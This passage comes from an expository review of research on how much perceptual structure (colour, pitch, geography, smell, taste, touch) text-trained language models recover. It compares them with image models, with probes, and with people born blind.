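When every share is all or nothing, this is the same sum as in the lemon example. A colour counts as matched if its largest share goes to the same colour on the other side. By chance, one colour in 93 would match.

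| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Correlation of ratings | Colours matched, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| LAB (a colour scale meant to follow human vision) | 0.71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| RGB (amounts of red, green and blue light) | 0.60 | 5 |
| people with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 |

The LAB scale correlates with human ratings almost as well as GPT-4 does, yet matching it to those ratings without labels fails almost completely. This matters for interpreting other research because most comparisons of models with people report only correlations. A correlation can be high when two colour maps group the same colours as reddish or bluish, even if they order the individual reds differently.

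GPT-4's result is impressive, and simple arithmetic on the hex codes doesn't explain it, since distances in RGB match only five colours. But GPT-4 may have learned from images as well as text. GPT-3.5, which is closer to a text-only learner, matched 11 colours. That is clearly better than chance, and it tended to confuse colours with similar ones, but its matching would be a poor basis for learning what "crimson" looks like.

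The bottom row of the table shows that blind matching can't line up the colours of people with typical colour vision and colour-blind people, even though both groups live among the same objects and the researchers recruited at least the typical group from an English-speaking region. Colour-blind people still use the word "red" to refer to red things, because other people have pointed at fire engines and told them they are red. A failed blind match therefore shows that a learner would need labels, as people do, not that its words fail to refer.

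### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as neural networks improve, they represent things in increasingly similar ways, whether they learn from text or from pictures. They would converge on a statistical model of the world that produced both. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real objects. Text and pictures would be two sets of shadows, and a good enough learner could work back from either to the objects. If the hypothesis is right, a language model would become partly grounded in vision just by getting better at language.

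The argument starts from an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description, with nothing lost in either. Two pictures then occur together exactly as often as their descriptions do, so pictures and descriptions have the same association scores (the PMI of the texture example). Some learners place items so that similarity approximates PMI, and such a learner would end up with the same map from pictures as from text.

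Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real sources can carry different information about the same thing. They give the example that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. In such cases, they expect the maps to agree only up to a limit set by the information the sources share. That limit could be low for hugs, because "She hugged him at the door" fits both a stiff pat on the back and a minute of sobbing into a coat.

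To measure agreement, they use a mutual nearest-neighbour score. They take a set of captioned pictures. For each item *i*, they list the *k* pictures closest to its picture in the image model, and the *k* captions closest to its caption in the language model. The item's score is the share of the two lists that overlaps:

*s*<sub>*i*</sub> = |*N*<sub>image</sub>(*i*) ∩ *N*<sub>text</sub>(*i*)| / *k*.

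The overall score is the average over all items, and it is 1 if the lists are always identical. Unlike blind matching, this procedure requires knowing which caption belongs to which picture.

On 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, better language models matched image models more closely. Longer captions also raised agreement, which was measured by comparing the two models' lists of each item's ten nearest neighbours (*k* = 10). But the best score was only 0.16, so the lists shared fewer than two items on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with much left to explain.

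### How much of the agreement is real

Scores like these can be misleading because even unrelated models agree somewhat by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out two ways model size inflates the scores. Larger models represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which raises the agreement expected by chance on several measures. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers, so larger models offer more pairs to choose from.

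Their correction is to shuffle the captions many times, so that they no longer belong to their pictures, and calculate the score each time. If τ is the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

max((*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

for a measure with a maximum of 1. A raw score of 0.40 with a τ of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

The correction weakened the trend for measures of the whole map. One of these, centred kernel alignment (CKA), gives most weight to the few directions in which items differ most. The correlation between image-language agreement on CKA and language model quality fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The neighbour score kept its correlation of about 0.85. Models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues found a similar pattern with video when the video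 model was large enough, and they propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that only neighbourhoods converge.

Knowing which items are neighbours may be enough to roughly match words to images without labels. When Schnaus and colleagues used only neighbour lists to match DINOv2's image representations with all-mpnet-base-v2's text representations on CIFAR-10, they got 59% right, compared with 69.5% when they used distances.

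### What happens with millions of pictures

In a small collection, however, pictures can be neighbours without being very similar. If a set of 1,024 pictures contains only three cars, they will be each other's neighbours in almost any sensible map, because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the test with up to 15 million captioned pictures.

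| | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| overlap among the 10 nearest | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| overlap for the single nearest | 0.058 | 0.001 |

In a collection of 15 million items, a picture's ten nearest neighbours and its caption's ten nearest share one item in about one case out of twelve. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, kept much higher scores on the larger collections, between 0.35 and 0.62. The harder test therefore doesn't fully explain the fall in agreement between pictures and captions.

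In one of the researchers' illustrations, the image model finds another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. Both are reasonable neighbours. Similarly, an image model might place a photograph of two people hugging next to one of two wrestlers, while a language model might place the photograph's caption next to one about a kiss at a railway station.

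Agreement stays stable if the neighbour lists grow with the collection, at 1% of its size. But 1% of a million pictures is 10,000, which is more like a category than a neighbourhood. In a collection of 1,024, the ten nearest neighbours are also about 1%. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the "local" agreement Gröger and colleagues found is agreement about broad categories. The two papers' data hardly conflict, and the difference is mostly about what counts as "local".

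The wrestling example again raises the question of what a model's internal states refer to. A state that is active for both hugs and wrestling holds might represent hugs and be mistaken about the wrestlers, or it might represent any two people with their arms around each other and be correct in both cases. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures of this kind can't settle it.

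### Whether better descriptions would help

Web captions may be a poor test of text, because many don't describe the picture at all. Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs in ImageNet, a collection sorted into a thousand categories. Longer descriptions helped only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

The researchers compared the remaining gap with how well two image models agree when both see the same pictures. Agreement between image and language models reached 83–92% of this ceiling on CKA, but only 51–58% on RSA, which compares the full order of all the distances. The RSA correlation was 0.75 when they kept only the three main directions in which the pictures differ, and fell to 0.55 when they added all the other directions. Each model's fine structure is consistent, and language models from different companies largely share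 it, so those other directions are not noise. The detailed order in language models is different from the one in image models.

Image and language models share some of the detail within categories, so it is too simple to say that text gets the categories right and the details wrong. Within a single category, such as one breed of dog, agreement reached 77–85% of the ceiling, a larger share than for the full order. Agreement on the categories themselves is also incomplete. On the averages for whole categories, image and language models correlated at 0.79, while even the least similar pair of image models reached 0.94.

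He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, are more optimistic about detail. They trained a linear map between the embeddings of a vision model and a language model, using matched pictures and captions, and tested it on pairs they had held back. Turning the pictures grey or rotating them slightly made little difference. Removing the objects or the background made the predictions worse, as did scrambling the words of the captions when the map predicted text embeddings from pictures. When people chose between two computer-generated pictures for the same prompt, the pictures they preferred also matched the text better.

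He and colleagues take this as evidence that the models share fine distinctions, and it is at least evidence that they share more than a list of nouns. But people may prefer one picture because the other left out half the prompt, and noticing that doesn't require a shared order among thousands of similar pictures. Another of their findings fits the cautious reading better. Averaging several captions of one picture, or several pictures for one caption, improved agreement. Averaging removes details specific to each example and keeps what the examples have in common, so it should help most if the common part is what text and pictures share. Schnaus and colleagues also averaged many pictures for every group, which may be one reason their small matches worked so well.

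This suggests that a camera without any labels would be quite useful to a text-only learner, but mainly for matching words to broad categories of things. The learner could probably tell food from furniture, and perhaps cats from dogs, but it would probably need to be told which of two similar soups a recipe describes.

### Whether the maps converge on language

If representations learned from different sources are becoming more alike, they could all be moving towards each other, or the others could be moving towards one of them. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* that the others are moving towards language. That would be good news for text-only learners, because the other representations would be converging on the kind they already learn.

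The evidence is a score that depends on the direction of a search. The search takes a picture and finds the captions nearest to its own caption. It then takes the pictures that belong to those captions, finds their nearest neighbours among the pictures, and succeeds if the original picture is one of them. The procedure can also search the pictures first and the captions second. In 530 of 638 pairings of an image model with a language model, it succeeded more often when it searched the captions first. The pattern was similar for language models paired with models of point clouds, which are sets of points that record an object's three-dimensional shape.

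The differences are tiny, though. The average success rates were 0.577 and 0.566 for images, and 0.628 and 0.598 for point clouds. Zhang and colleagues also report a simulation in which the same asymmetry appears just because one map packs its items more tightly than the other. Language models do pack items tightly, so that alone may explain the asymmetry, without any destination. The asymmetry also doesn't change with model size, and all the models compared had finished training, so it is weak evidence that anything is moving. The image comparison uses only 1,024 captioned pictures, so it probably provides little evidence about fine detail.

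### Touch and smell

All of these tests use pictures, video, three-dimensional shapes or sound. Koepke and colleagues found the same fall in fine-grained agreement when they compared text with 100,000 videos and with 100,000 sound recordings. Better language models agreed slightly more with the video model but no more with the sound model, perhaps because the recordings had short captions.

Nobody seems to have published a blind match for touch, taste or smell. The closest case for touch is William Molyneux's 1688 question of whether someone born blind who gained sight could tell shapes apart by looking. Huh and colleagues predict that such a person would fail at first, then quickly learn to connect what they saw with shapes they knew by touch. A study they cite, of children who were born blind and later gained sight, supports this prediction. But children can handle an object while looking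 at it, so they can get as many matched examples as they like. A text-only learner with a new pressure sensor would need someone to tell it which sensations were, for example, a hug.

Research on smell also relies on matched examples. *Learning Perceptual Geometry of Natural Odor Mixtures from LLM-Derived Descriptions* (2026) trains a model on smell descriptions written by a language model. The model's map of molecules agreed with independent human descriptions of their odours, and the agreement disappeared when the researchers scrambled the molecules' identities. Descriptions of smell and taste worked better than descriptions of other properties. *What Images Cannot Say* (2026) trains a system on smell data, images and text together, and finds that it works best when a model that accepts images also guesses in words what a scene would smell like. Both studies suggest that text contains usable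 information about smell, but neither tests whether a learner could find out by itself which smell is which.

*AromaGen* (2026) describes an experiment in which people sniffed a scent and described it, and a language model tried to identify the scent from their description. The results were limited and varied from scent to scent. A direct test like this is complicated because the model has to rely on people's descriptions, and English speakers find smells difficult to describe.

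Whether smell words can be matched to smells without labels might depend on the language of the text. In Malay, shape is the easiest sensory domain to put into words and smell is the hardest, but Xie and Alanwar cite a finding that the order is reversed in Umpila, an Aboriginal Australian language. If there were enough Umpila writing to train a learner, that learner might have a much better map of smells to match with a sensor's.

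## How much colour, sound and space text-trained models recover

Matching without labels is hard, and people don't learn colour words that way. In an easier test, researchers supply the labels and measure how much of a sense's structure the model recovers. They have tested colour most often because psychologists have mapped it thoroughly.

### Colour words

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used the names that 51 Americans gave to 330 colour samples. They placed each of the 18 most common names in the LAB colour space, at the average position of its samples. They took embeddings of the same 18 words from three text-trained models, including BERT. To keep the contexts alike, they put every colour word into the same 366 sentences describing the colour of skirts, fans and other objects.

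The researchers first compared the two sets of distances with RSA, using a rank correlation called Kendall's τ. This is the share of comparisons on which two rankings agree, minus the share on which they disagree. BERT's best score in these sentences was 0.24, so it agreed with the colour scale about which colours are more alike roughly 62% of the time. That is better than chance, since the correlation disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours, but barely better than the 0.23 scored by fastText, an older system with one fixed embedding per word.

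Their second method made the models look much better. They fitted a linear map, which predicts each colour coordinate as a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding. For BERT, the map explained 76 percentage points more of the variation in colour than it did when they randomly reassigned the colours. Simple word counts scored 70 to 72 points. However, many samples share a name, so the map could learn where "green" belongs from some green samples and then predict the others, without ever having to place an unfamiliar colour word.

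BERT and the colour scale matched mainly in how they grouped colours. In both, violet was close to purple, lavender and pink, and far from olive and black, but the order within such groups didn't match consistently. Xie and Alanwar cite a similar finding for concepts in general, that model embeddings recover the boundaries of human categories but lose finer distinctions.

Abdou and colleagues also found that models recovered warm colours better than cool ones, perhaps because the objects people talk about are more often red or yellow, while blues and greens are more often in the background. Colour words that appear in many fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", did worse. Words that appear more often in plain statements like "the banana is yellow" did no better than others, so most of the information doesn't seem to come from explicit statements.

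### The green banana

A model could correctly place yellow between orange and green and still give the wrong colour for bananas. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana", because writers seldom mention a banana's colour unless it is unusual. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) tested whether models reproduce this reporting bias. They had people rate how often 521 common objects come in each of 11 colours, and compared the ratings with the predictions of 14 text-trained models.

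The models' colour predictions matched word counts from books more closely than human ratings. For the 198 objects with one typical colour, such as carrots and spinach, the predictions correlated at 0.63 with the word counts and at 0.40 with the ratings. The best model, RoBERTa, picked the typical colour 43% of the time, about the same as counting phrases. Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone inherently limits what a model can understand.

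That conclusion lasted about a year. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave the same objects to much larger text-trained models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. These are the scores on objects with one typical colour:

| | Typical colour correct |
|---|---|
| phrase counts from Google's books | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa | 42.9% |
| smallest GPT-3, with five worked examples | 19.7% |
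| largest GPT-3, with no examples | 71.2% |
| largest GPT-3, with five worked examples | 82.3% |
| largest PaLM, with five worked examples | 80.8% |

Only one of the ten PaLM errors that Liu and colleagues analysed was a clear mistake (red picnic baskets). Across all 521 objects, larger GPT-3 models kept getting closer to the human ratings, while their correlation with the phrase counts levelled off.

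The phrase counts are biased, but counting adjacent words also misses colour information expressed in other ways. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may have learned what words like "most" mean, or remembered longer passages that state an object's colour, but they couldn't tell which. In either case, the text contained the typical colours, and the smaller models had failed to extract them.

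Paik and colleagues had also found that CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, did better than the text-only models. A small network trained on CLIP's embeddings of 311 objects reached a correlation of 0.64 with people's judgements, compared with 0.55 for the best text-only model. But these models were small, so the result doesn't show how much pictures would add to a model the size of GPT-3.

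Later colour results are stronger, but they don't isolate what text contributes. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* reports that GPT-4's ratings of how closely colours are associated with concepts correlate strongly with people's. GPT-4 also did well when Kawakita and colleagues matched colours without labels. However, GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, as have the leading models of 2026.

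### Pitch, loudness and the sound of an oboe

Images are a less likely explanation for what models know about sound. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar two stimuli are, such as two tones or two instruments. Each prompt included three worked examples with real human ratings. The researchers averaged ten answers for every pair and correlated the averages with human data. These are the correlations they highlight for each sense:

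| | Stimuli | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones across two octaves | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 spoken consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

For each of the top three, a number or code describes the stimuli well. A model given the levels of two tones, 71 and 74 decibels, can judge their similarity in loudness by subtraction. For timbre, it has only names such as "oboe" and "bassoon", plus whatever people have written about how they sound. The high correlations are therefore weaker evidence about hearing than they appear.

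Subtraction doesn't fully explain the pitch ratings, though. Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart as more similar than notes slightly closer together. The models' similarity ratings showed the same rise at 12 semitones, or one octave, and when the researchers arranged the notes by similarity, they formed a spiral with one turn per octave. Music teachers have explained octaves in writing for centuries, so a text-only learner had plenty of chances to pick this up.

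The score for consonants is also better than it looks, because people don't agree much about them. When Marjieh and colleagues split the human raters into two halves, their ratings correlated at only 0.46 for consonants, compared with 0.90 for pitch. GPT-4's scores were at least as high for both.

GPT-4's access to images doesn't seem to have mattered much. It beat the average of the two older models by 0.15 on colour, and by similar margins on pitch (0.16) and consonants (0.14), where pictures should be of little use. Marjieh and colleagues attribute the gains to its richer training text.

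In another test, people and models named 330 colours, in English and in Russian, from a list of 15 names. Russian has separate basic words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*). GPT-4 used both when the prompt was in Russian, although the colour codes were the same as in the English version. It gave *siniy* as the main name for 18 colours and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. In English it called 46 colours turquoise, about three times as many as people did. So it had learned that the two languages divide up blue differently, but it put the borders in somewhat different places than people did.

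Models' ratings of how strongly people experience things through each sense are distorted in similar ways. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) finds that GPT-4 and GPT-4o match people's ratings more closely than GPT-3.5 does. But GPT-4 gave the maximum rating for vision unusually often, and GPT-4o rated hearing higher than people did.

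### Directions from a few examples

Abdou and colleagues' linear map had examples of every common colour name. A harder test is to teach a model what a few words refer to and see whether it can work out the others. Patel and Pavlick (2022) did this in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, using small typed grids of zeros with a single 1. A grid with the 1 in the top right corner was labelled "northeast". The model might see examples of north and east, then have to name a grid showing south. For colours, the model saw codes for the amounts of red, green and blue light. It might learn mostly from shades of red, then have to name navy blue.

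GPT-3 could have memorised that (255, 0, 0) is red, since tables of such codes are all over the web. Patel and Pavlick therefore also rotated each world, so that every word referred to the wrong thing but the relations among the words stayed the same. Someone lost in a wood who is told that east is "north" will infer that west is "south", and a model that uses relations should do likewise. In a third version, they assigned the words at random, which destroyed the relations. These are GPT-3's scores on words it had not seen examples of:

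| | Original | Rotated | Random | Guessing among suitable words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | about 0% |

GPT-3 did almost as well in the rotated worlds as in the real one, so it wasn't relying on memory. But it wasn't very accurate, even with lenient marking that accepted "red" for "deep tuscan red". With three attempts, it got at least 60% of the directions right. The far smaller GPT-2 models mostly did no better than guessing.

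The result bears on Newman's objection. The relations among compass words would still hold if every direction were rotated by the same amount, so a learner can't work out from them which way is north. Once someone identifies north and east, the learner can work out the other directions from those relations. So a text-only learner fitted with a new sensor might need only a few labelled examples for each sense, if it already has the right relations among the words.

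### Places and dates

For real geography, the relations are very good. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave place names such as "Caspian Sea" to Llama-2, a family of text-trained models from Meta, and recorded the internal state at the end of each name. They fitted a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from that state and tested it on other places. They did the same with dates, such as when a historical figure died or a song came out. An R² of 1 means that the probe predicts all the variation, and 0 means that it does no better than always guessing the average. For the largest model, the scores were:

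| | R² |
|---|---|
| places around the world | 0.91 |
| places in the United States | 0.86 |
| places in New York City | 0.36 |
| deaths of historical figures | 0.84 |
| songs, films and books | 0.89 |
| news headlines | 0.75 |

Results were worst for New York, as Gurnee and Tegmark expected, because its list included obscure schools, bridges and housing projects. Larger models still did better than smaller ones on that list. More flexible probes hardly improved on linear ones for any of the six lists.

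### What a successful probe shows

Some of the world map that a probe finds in Llama-2 could come from the probe itself. Suppose the model represents only which country each place is in. A probe could learn to assign a latitude of 46 degrees to places in France and 36 degrees to places in Japan, and would then put every town near the middle of its country. That would give a high R², even though the model did not represent where France is in relation to Japan.

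Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out a whole country while fitting the probe. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so random guessing would score 0.5. Leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right position. This suggests that the model represents roughly how countries are arranged, and the probe converts this into degrees of latitude and longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark call the evidence weak, since the model could instead be combining larger regions that cross national borders.

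Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, propose that if the tester supplies the means of reading a system's internal state, the reading should be credited to the measuring instrument, not the system. By this rule, Llama-2 gets credit for the arrangement of the countries but not for their latitudes. Likewise, a probe that reads "rough" or "loud" from a model's internal state doesn't show that the model connects that state to anything rough or loud.

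A model may not use the information a probe finds in it, so researchers test for use by altering the model's internal state. Li and colleagues describe a network from 2017 that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its artificial neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and when researchers fixed that neuron at a high or low value, the network wrote positive or negative reviews. Gurnee and Tegmark experimented with a neuron that tracked dates, and fixing it at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a famous book or song was written. That result is better evidence of use than a high R², though it covers only a small part of what the probes found.

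A failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks spatial information. In Berdnikov and Liokumovich's study of the night sky, the probe's best R² was between 0.65 and 0.85 on the models where it worked, but it did badly on gpt-oss. When they asked gpt-oss directly for coordinates, it placed over 70% of the objects within one degree. Results also depended on the prompt. The spherical layout of the stars was clear when the prompt was an unfinished sentence about what lay near a star, but faint when the sentence was about the star's age, brightness or discoverer. A researcher who had tried only the second kind of prompt might have concluded that the models had no map of the sky.

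### Telling a model to see or hear

If the prompt affects what a probe can find, it might also affect how closely a text-only model resembles one trained on images or sounds. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave the text-trained model Qwen3 captions of pictures and sounds. Some prompts asked it to imagine seeing what the caption described, some asked it to imagine hearing it, and some did neither. Qwen3 then wrote a 128-token continuation, and the researchers averaged its internal states over that text. They compared the result with representations from the picture model DINOv2 and from BEATs, a model trained only on sounds. Like Huh and colleagues, they measured similarity by the overlap between the models' lists of nearest neighbours.

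Prompting Qwen3 to see brought it closer to the picture model and further from the sound model, and prompting it to hear did the opposite. Larger versions showed a stronger effect. The effect depended on Qwen3 generating text. When the researchers used only the internal states from reading the caption, the same prompts made the match worse.

One caption was just "Nasi goreng Pattaya". Without a prompt telling it to see, Qwen3 wrote about where the dish is popular, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a skink from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the prompt, Qwen3 described fried rice, an omelette and shrimp, and the nearest neighbours were other foods, as they were for the picture model.

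The improvement depended on sensory words that fit the scene. Adding ten random visual words to each caption reduced the match, and so did rewriting Qwen3's continuations without sensory language. The title's "perceive" is too strong, because the model never received a picture. It described from memory how fried rice looks, and that description led to the match with the picture model.

This supports the suspicion that models have learned more about the senses than they use by default. But the practical gain was small. When a similar model answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone, asking it to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.8% to 67.1%. The agreement scores were also measured on about 1,000 captions at a time, and Koepke and colleagues found that agreement in collections of that size mostly reflects broad categories.

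### People born blind

People blind from birth are the closest human comparison to a model that has learned about colour from text. They acquire a good deal of coherent knowledge about colour, which empiricist philosophers from John Locke onwards thought impossible. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, and they can reason about why things have the colours they do. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* describes a study in which blind and sighted adults judged the similarity of visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" almost identically.

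Kim, Elli and Bedny compared what blind and sighted adults know about how animals look. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that both groups in this study agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group judged bears to be larger than cows. Xie and Alanwar add that the two groups agreed on most aspects of appearance but diverged on colour. One plausible reason is that people can infer many features from the kind of animal. Someone who knows that bears are mammals from cold places can guess that they have fur, but has no such obvious clue that flamingos are pink.

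*Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of natural things, such as bananas, and of objects whose colour has a function, such as stop signs, than about the colours of other manufactured objects. Stop signs are usually red for a reason that people mention.

Large models did well on typical colours, which blind people find relatively hard. The tests used different objects, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that blind people's difficulty may be partly that they take in too few words. By the age of 20, a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that large language models train on a thousand to a hundred thousand times as many. Text might contain the colours of most animals, even if no one person takes in enough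 of it to learn them.

People can also know an object's colour without using it to judge what the object is like. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which most of the blind participants accurately named the colours of fruit and vegetables, but didn't use colour when they sorted the same items into groups. Yellowness is part of what makes a lemon like a banana for a sighted person, but for these participants it seems to have been a fact that didn't affect much else. Models may likewise state facts about the senses correctly without using them in other judgements.

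Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age also judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. Language can apparently convey a simple association like this one without its full strength.

Not every difference between blind and sighted people's judgements is a gap in knowledge. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that the two groups disagree more about how similar two birds are, such as a crow and a dove, than about how similar two places are, such as a swamp and a bay. Sighted people in industrialised societies rely heavily on appearance when they compare animals, while experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on behaviour and habitat. A blind person who judges the similarity of crows and doves differently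 from sighted people may therefore be comparing traits other than appearance.

It is less clear whether word statistics explain what blind people know. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* reanalysed an experiment in which people decided whether strings of letters were real words. Blind participants were faster than sighted ones on words that appear in similar contexts to many other words, which suggests that they rely more on how words are used in text. But the experiment measured how fast people recognised words, and someone could recognise "elephant" quickly without knowing how big elephants are.

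### What blind people have that a model lacks

A blind adult who learns that elephants are larger than bears already understands size from climbing stairs and reaching around things. Fur is easy to explain to someone who has stroked a cat. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* shows how much such physical experience matters. When asked to describe things with silent gestures, blind people produced fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects too large or distant to handle, but about as many for objects they could hold. To describe a banana, people in both groups might mime peeling one, which they have done but a text-only learner has only read about.

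Blind people also learn language differently from a model. They can ask questions, and other people can hand them objects and name each one. Their brains also adapt to blindness. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes evidence that areas which normally process vision respond to language in people born blind, and that blind people may understand complicated sentences better than sighted people. Their success with colour may therefore depend partly on brains that have reorganised around hearing and touch.

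Research on blindness gives good evidence that words can teach people much of the structure of one missing sense, but weaker evidence about a learner that lacks all of them. A blind person who is told that a colour is "warm" or "loud" can draw on having felt a radiator and heard a drum, whereas a text-only learner has to learn those words from text too.

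## How much touch, taste, smell and movement text-trained models recover

People write far more about how things look than about how they taste. *SLIM-LLMs* (2025), a study of sensory language and writing style, cites a count in which visual words dominate among nouns, verbs and adjectives. It also cites a ranking of the senses that a linguist proposed as universal in 1983: vision first, then hearing, touch, smell and taste. If models learn about each sense in proportion to how much people write about it, they should do worst on smell and taste, the senses that matter most for food.

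These senses are also harder to test than color, because no everyday code specifies the feel of wool the way a hex code specifies a shade of red. Most researchers therefore ask models to rate words, then compare the models' ratings with people's.

### Ratings of 4,442 words

Xu and colleagues did this for about 4,442 words, using two sets of human ratings. The Lancaster norms have six scales for the senses and five for parts of the body. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated words on scales that aren't about a particular sense. The researchers used seven of these scales, including valence (how good or bad something is), arousal (how exciting or calming it is) and concreteness.

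Researchers tested 2023 versions of four models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images. The original Lancaster question, "to what extent do you experience" a word, kept producing the reply that a model has no body, so the researchers changed "you" to "human beings".

People disagree about these ratings, so Xu and colleagues tested whether a model's ratings matched a person's about as closely as another person's did. They compared four models with people on seven Glasgow scales, and in 16 of the 28 comparisons the model's match was not measurably worse than another person's. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for parts of the body.

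GPT-4 achieved all six successes on the Lancaster scales. The two text-trained models succeeded in 6 of their 14 Glasgow comparisons, but in none of their 22 comparisons for the senses and the body.

The models did much better at rating whether something is pleasant. GPT-3.5's valence ratings correlated at 0.90 with people's, so a model can correctly rate hugs as pleasant and blisters as unpleasant while its ratings of how much either involves touch are wrong. Information about pleasantness is probably more useful to an assistant that plans someone's week. But valence is a single average for each word, so it doesn't show how much someone who dislikes touch would value a hug, or whether a phone call could replace it.

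### What images added

The gaps varied a lot between senses and models. The figures below are Cohen's *d*, which here is the average correlation between two people minus the average correlation between the model and a person, in standard deviations. Zero means the model resembles a person as much as another person does, and a negative figure means it resembles them more than another person does.

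| | GPT-3.5 (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | PaLM (text) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch | 1.25 | −0.43 | 3.98 | 3.84 |
| Vision | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Hearing | 1.49 | 1.11 | 3.44 | 4.16 |
| Sensations inside the body | 1.84 | 0.11 | 3.46 | 4.06 |
| Smell | 2.26 | 0.30 | 4.85 | 4.22 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |

Every model except GPT-4 did worst on smell and taste, as the vocabulary ranking predicts. Touch fits the ranking less well, since GPT-3.5 did best on it.

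Xu and colleagues then tested whether images explain why the newer models did better. For each of the 18 scales, they measured how closely people's ratings follow their vision ratings. The link is strong for imageability (how easily a word brings something to mind), at 0.69, and almost absent for taste, at 0.01. The strength of this link accounted for 70% of the variation across scales in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Touch has a fairly strong link to vision, which makes sense because people can both see and feel that a brick has corners.

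Taste fits this explanation poorly. The gap on taste fell from 2.79 to 0.05 with GPT-4, although photographs show very little about taste. Gemini was also trained on images, but its gap was still 5.03. The 70% figure and these gaps don't strictly contradict each other, because the 70% comes from ratings averaged over many people and the gaps come from comparisons with individuals. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its access to images. A bigger model with more training text may have learned from more writing about food, or may be better at following the instructions for a rating scale.

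In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, GPT-4's taste ratings correlated with people's at 0.474, the same as the average correlation between two people. GPT-3.5 reached 0.387, so it may not have been very far behind on taste.

### How to score a lemon

Part of the problem with taste and smell is statistical. Most words have nothing to do with either sense, so nearly all the human ratings are close to zero. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, tested eight models on the same norms and found that the results for these two senses depended heavily on the kind of correlation used.

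An invented example shows how large the difference can be.

| | Person's taste rating | Model's taste rating |
|---|---|---|
| lemon | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| chair | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| cloud | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| ticket | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| sock | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The model correctly rates the lemon as the only item with much of a taste, and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the columns is 0.99. The rank (Spearman) correlation compares only the order of the ratings. It is exactly zero because the model reverses the order of the four tasteless items, although their order doesn't matter.

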